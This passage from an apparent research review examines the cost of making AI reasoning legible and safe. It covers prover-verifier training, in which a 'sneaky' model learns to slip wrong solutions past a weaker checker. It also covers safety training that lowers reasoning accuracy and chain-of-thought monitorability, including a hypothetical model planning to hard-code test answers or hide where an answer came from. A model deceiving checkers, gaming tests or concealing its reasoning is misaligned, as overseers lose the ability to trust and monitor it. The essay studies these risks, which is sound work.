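The clearest evidence of a positive tax on reasoning comes from OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues first trained a model only to get right answers to school arithmetic problems. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

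The researchers then trained the model to convince a checker with about a thousandth of its computing power. The model tried to write correct solutions that the checker would accept when in a "helpful" role, and to get wrong ones past it when in a "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new checker on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge the model's solutions before this training.

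This improved the model's accuracy only half as much as training on right answers alone. Kim and Lee report accuracies of 60% and 80%, a positive alignment tax of about 20 points if the training budgets were similar.

The reward may explain part of the loss. Let s be the amount by which the checker's score for a solution exceeds the average for that problem. In the helpful role, the reward was

s, if s is above 0 and the answer is right

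−s, if s is above 0 and the answer is wrong

−1, if s is 0 or less.

A right answer that the checker rated unconvincing therefore earned −1, while a wrong answer with s = 0.5 earned −0.5. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the checker then didn't become steadily harder to fool. Another possible cause is that the same network learned to write both right and wrong answers, and practice at the wrong ones may have interfered with the right ones.

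These experiments also help show what happens when a model becomes much larger than its checker. The method worked with a checker a thousand times smaller than the model. When the checker was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak models whose solutions were hard to follow. When the checker was as large as the model, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because the model could predict the checker's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped. All versions relied on an answer key.

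Kim and Lee avoided the tax by having a second model rewrite the solutions. On new problems, this model kept the original answer 99.8% of the time. They also suggest that the ordinary method loses performance simply because the model has to write its checkable solution without any private working beforehand. If they are right, much of the tax comes from using the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. But although a rewritten solution shows a reader why the answer is right, it doesn't show how the first model found it.

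This tax comes from making reasoning legible, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that rewarding soundness can raise accuracy. A developer who wants reasoning to be both sound and legible may gain accuracy by rewarding soundness but lose some by rewarding legibility.

### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also weaken its reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length to imitate refusals of harmful questions. One set of 1,000 examples contained long chains of thought, and another contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

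| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason at length | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason at length | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After long refusals | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| After short refusals | 32.49% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model much safer but left it less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason at length. The long refusals lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. The team that created the long examples had reported that the examples could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues didn't find this. The results varied by model. In a second model, related to the one that had written the long examples, the examples lowered accuracy on the science test by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. In a third, accuracy fell by 8 points and harmful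 answers rose slightly.

These figures probably overstate what a careful developer would lose. The model was trained only on refusals for five passes through the data, whereas OpenAI recovered most of InstructGPT's lost performance by mixing ordinary text into its training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other remedies, such as freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

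The size of the tax also depends on the baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for making reasoning models safer, defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. Suppose a model scores 60% before safety training and 62% afterwards, but would have scored 65% if the developer had used the same resources for ordinary training. There is no tax by that definition, but there is a tax of 3 points relative to ordinary training.

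Refusing harmful requests and reasoning soundly are different goals, and these models learned by imitation rather than from a process reward, so the losses aren't evidence against rewarding sound steps. They do show that a negative alignment tax for one method in mathematics is weak evidence of how much performance a model loses when it is made safe as a whole.

### The case for leaving reasoning unrewarded

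Some researchers think developers should be wary of rewarding visible reasoning even where it improves performance. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that when only the answer earns a reward, training doesn't directly push the chain of thought to look good, so it may contain things that training discourages in the model's answers, such as an intention to cheat. On hard problems, current models also have to use the chain as working memory, so some of the thinking behind a complicated plan should appear there. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning works far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

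Rewarding a model's reasoning encourages it to write what the grader scores highly, so the reasoning may reveal less about how the model reached its decision. If so, a process reward could improve accuracy and soundness but make the model harder to monitor. Whether its alignment tax is negative would depend on which of these properties matters more.

Korbak and colleagues accept that rewarding reasoning may sometimes be justified. They think process supervision might make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. They say a developer could reasonably accept slightly worse monitoring in exchange for much better alignment.

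One reply is that checking whether a step is valid is different from penalising thoughts that people find objectionable. Suppose a model working on a program writes, "The tests cover only three cases, so I can store those three answers and skip the rest." Penalising objectionable thoughts would give the model an incentive to leave this sentence out. A grader that checks only validity would not mark it down, because the inference is correct, so the model could keep writing such thoughts where a monitor can catch them.

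The distinction is useful, but it isn't a complete defence. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to the fraction problem. Under an outcome reward, it can write "I have seen this before, and the answer is 14" and still get full marks. A validity grader would reject that line as a derivation, so the model scores better by writing out algebra it didn't use. Its solution becomes sounder but conceals where the answer came from. A language model acting as a validity grader may also mark down a thought for objectionable content, whatever its instructions. Korbak and colleagues list both valid steps and inoffensive content among the things process supervision might reward, and call for more research on the trade-offs.

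Leaving the reasoning unrewarded also has risks. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy training on outcomes could make chains of thought drift away from readable language, as the arithmetic solutions in OpenAI's experiment did. A compromise is to grade a separate written solution and leave the private chain unrewarded. This reduces the pressure on the chain but doesn't remove it, because the same network usually writes both texts, and habits learned in one can spread to the other.

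### What laboratories have said about their practice

In a note added to its Claude Opus 4.5 report in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. That policy rules out rewarding sound private reasoning as well as penalizing objectionable thoughts.

The policy has been hard to carry out. In 2026, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and argues that an earlier mistake of this kind should already have led the company to change its procedures. Anthropic returned to the problem in August 2026. According to a news summary on the investment site Webull, the exposure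 affected at least 2.7% of training episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring that below 0.1%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought "a core goal of the research program". It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning. Rewarding valid steps is compatible with that goal if developers can show that the reasoning remains informative.
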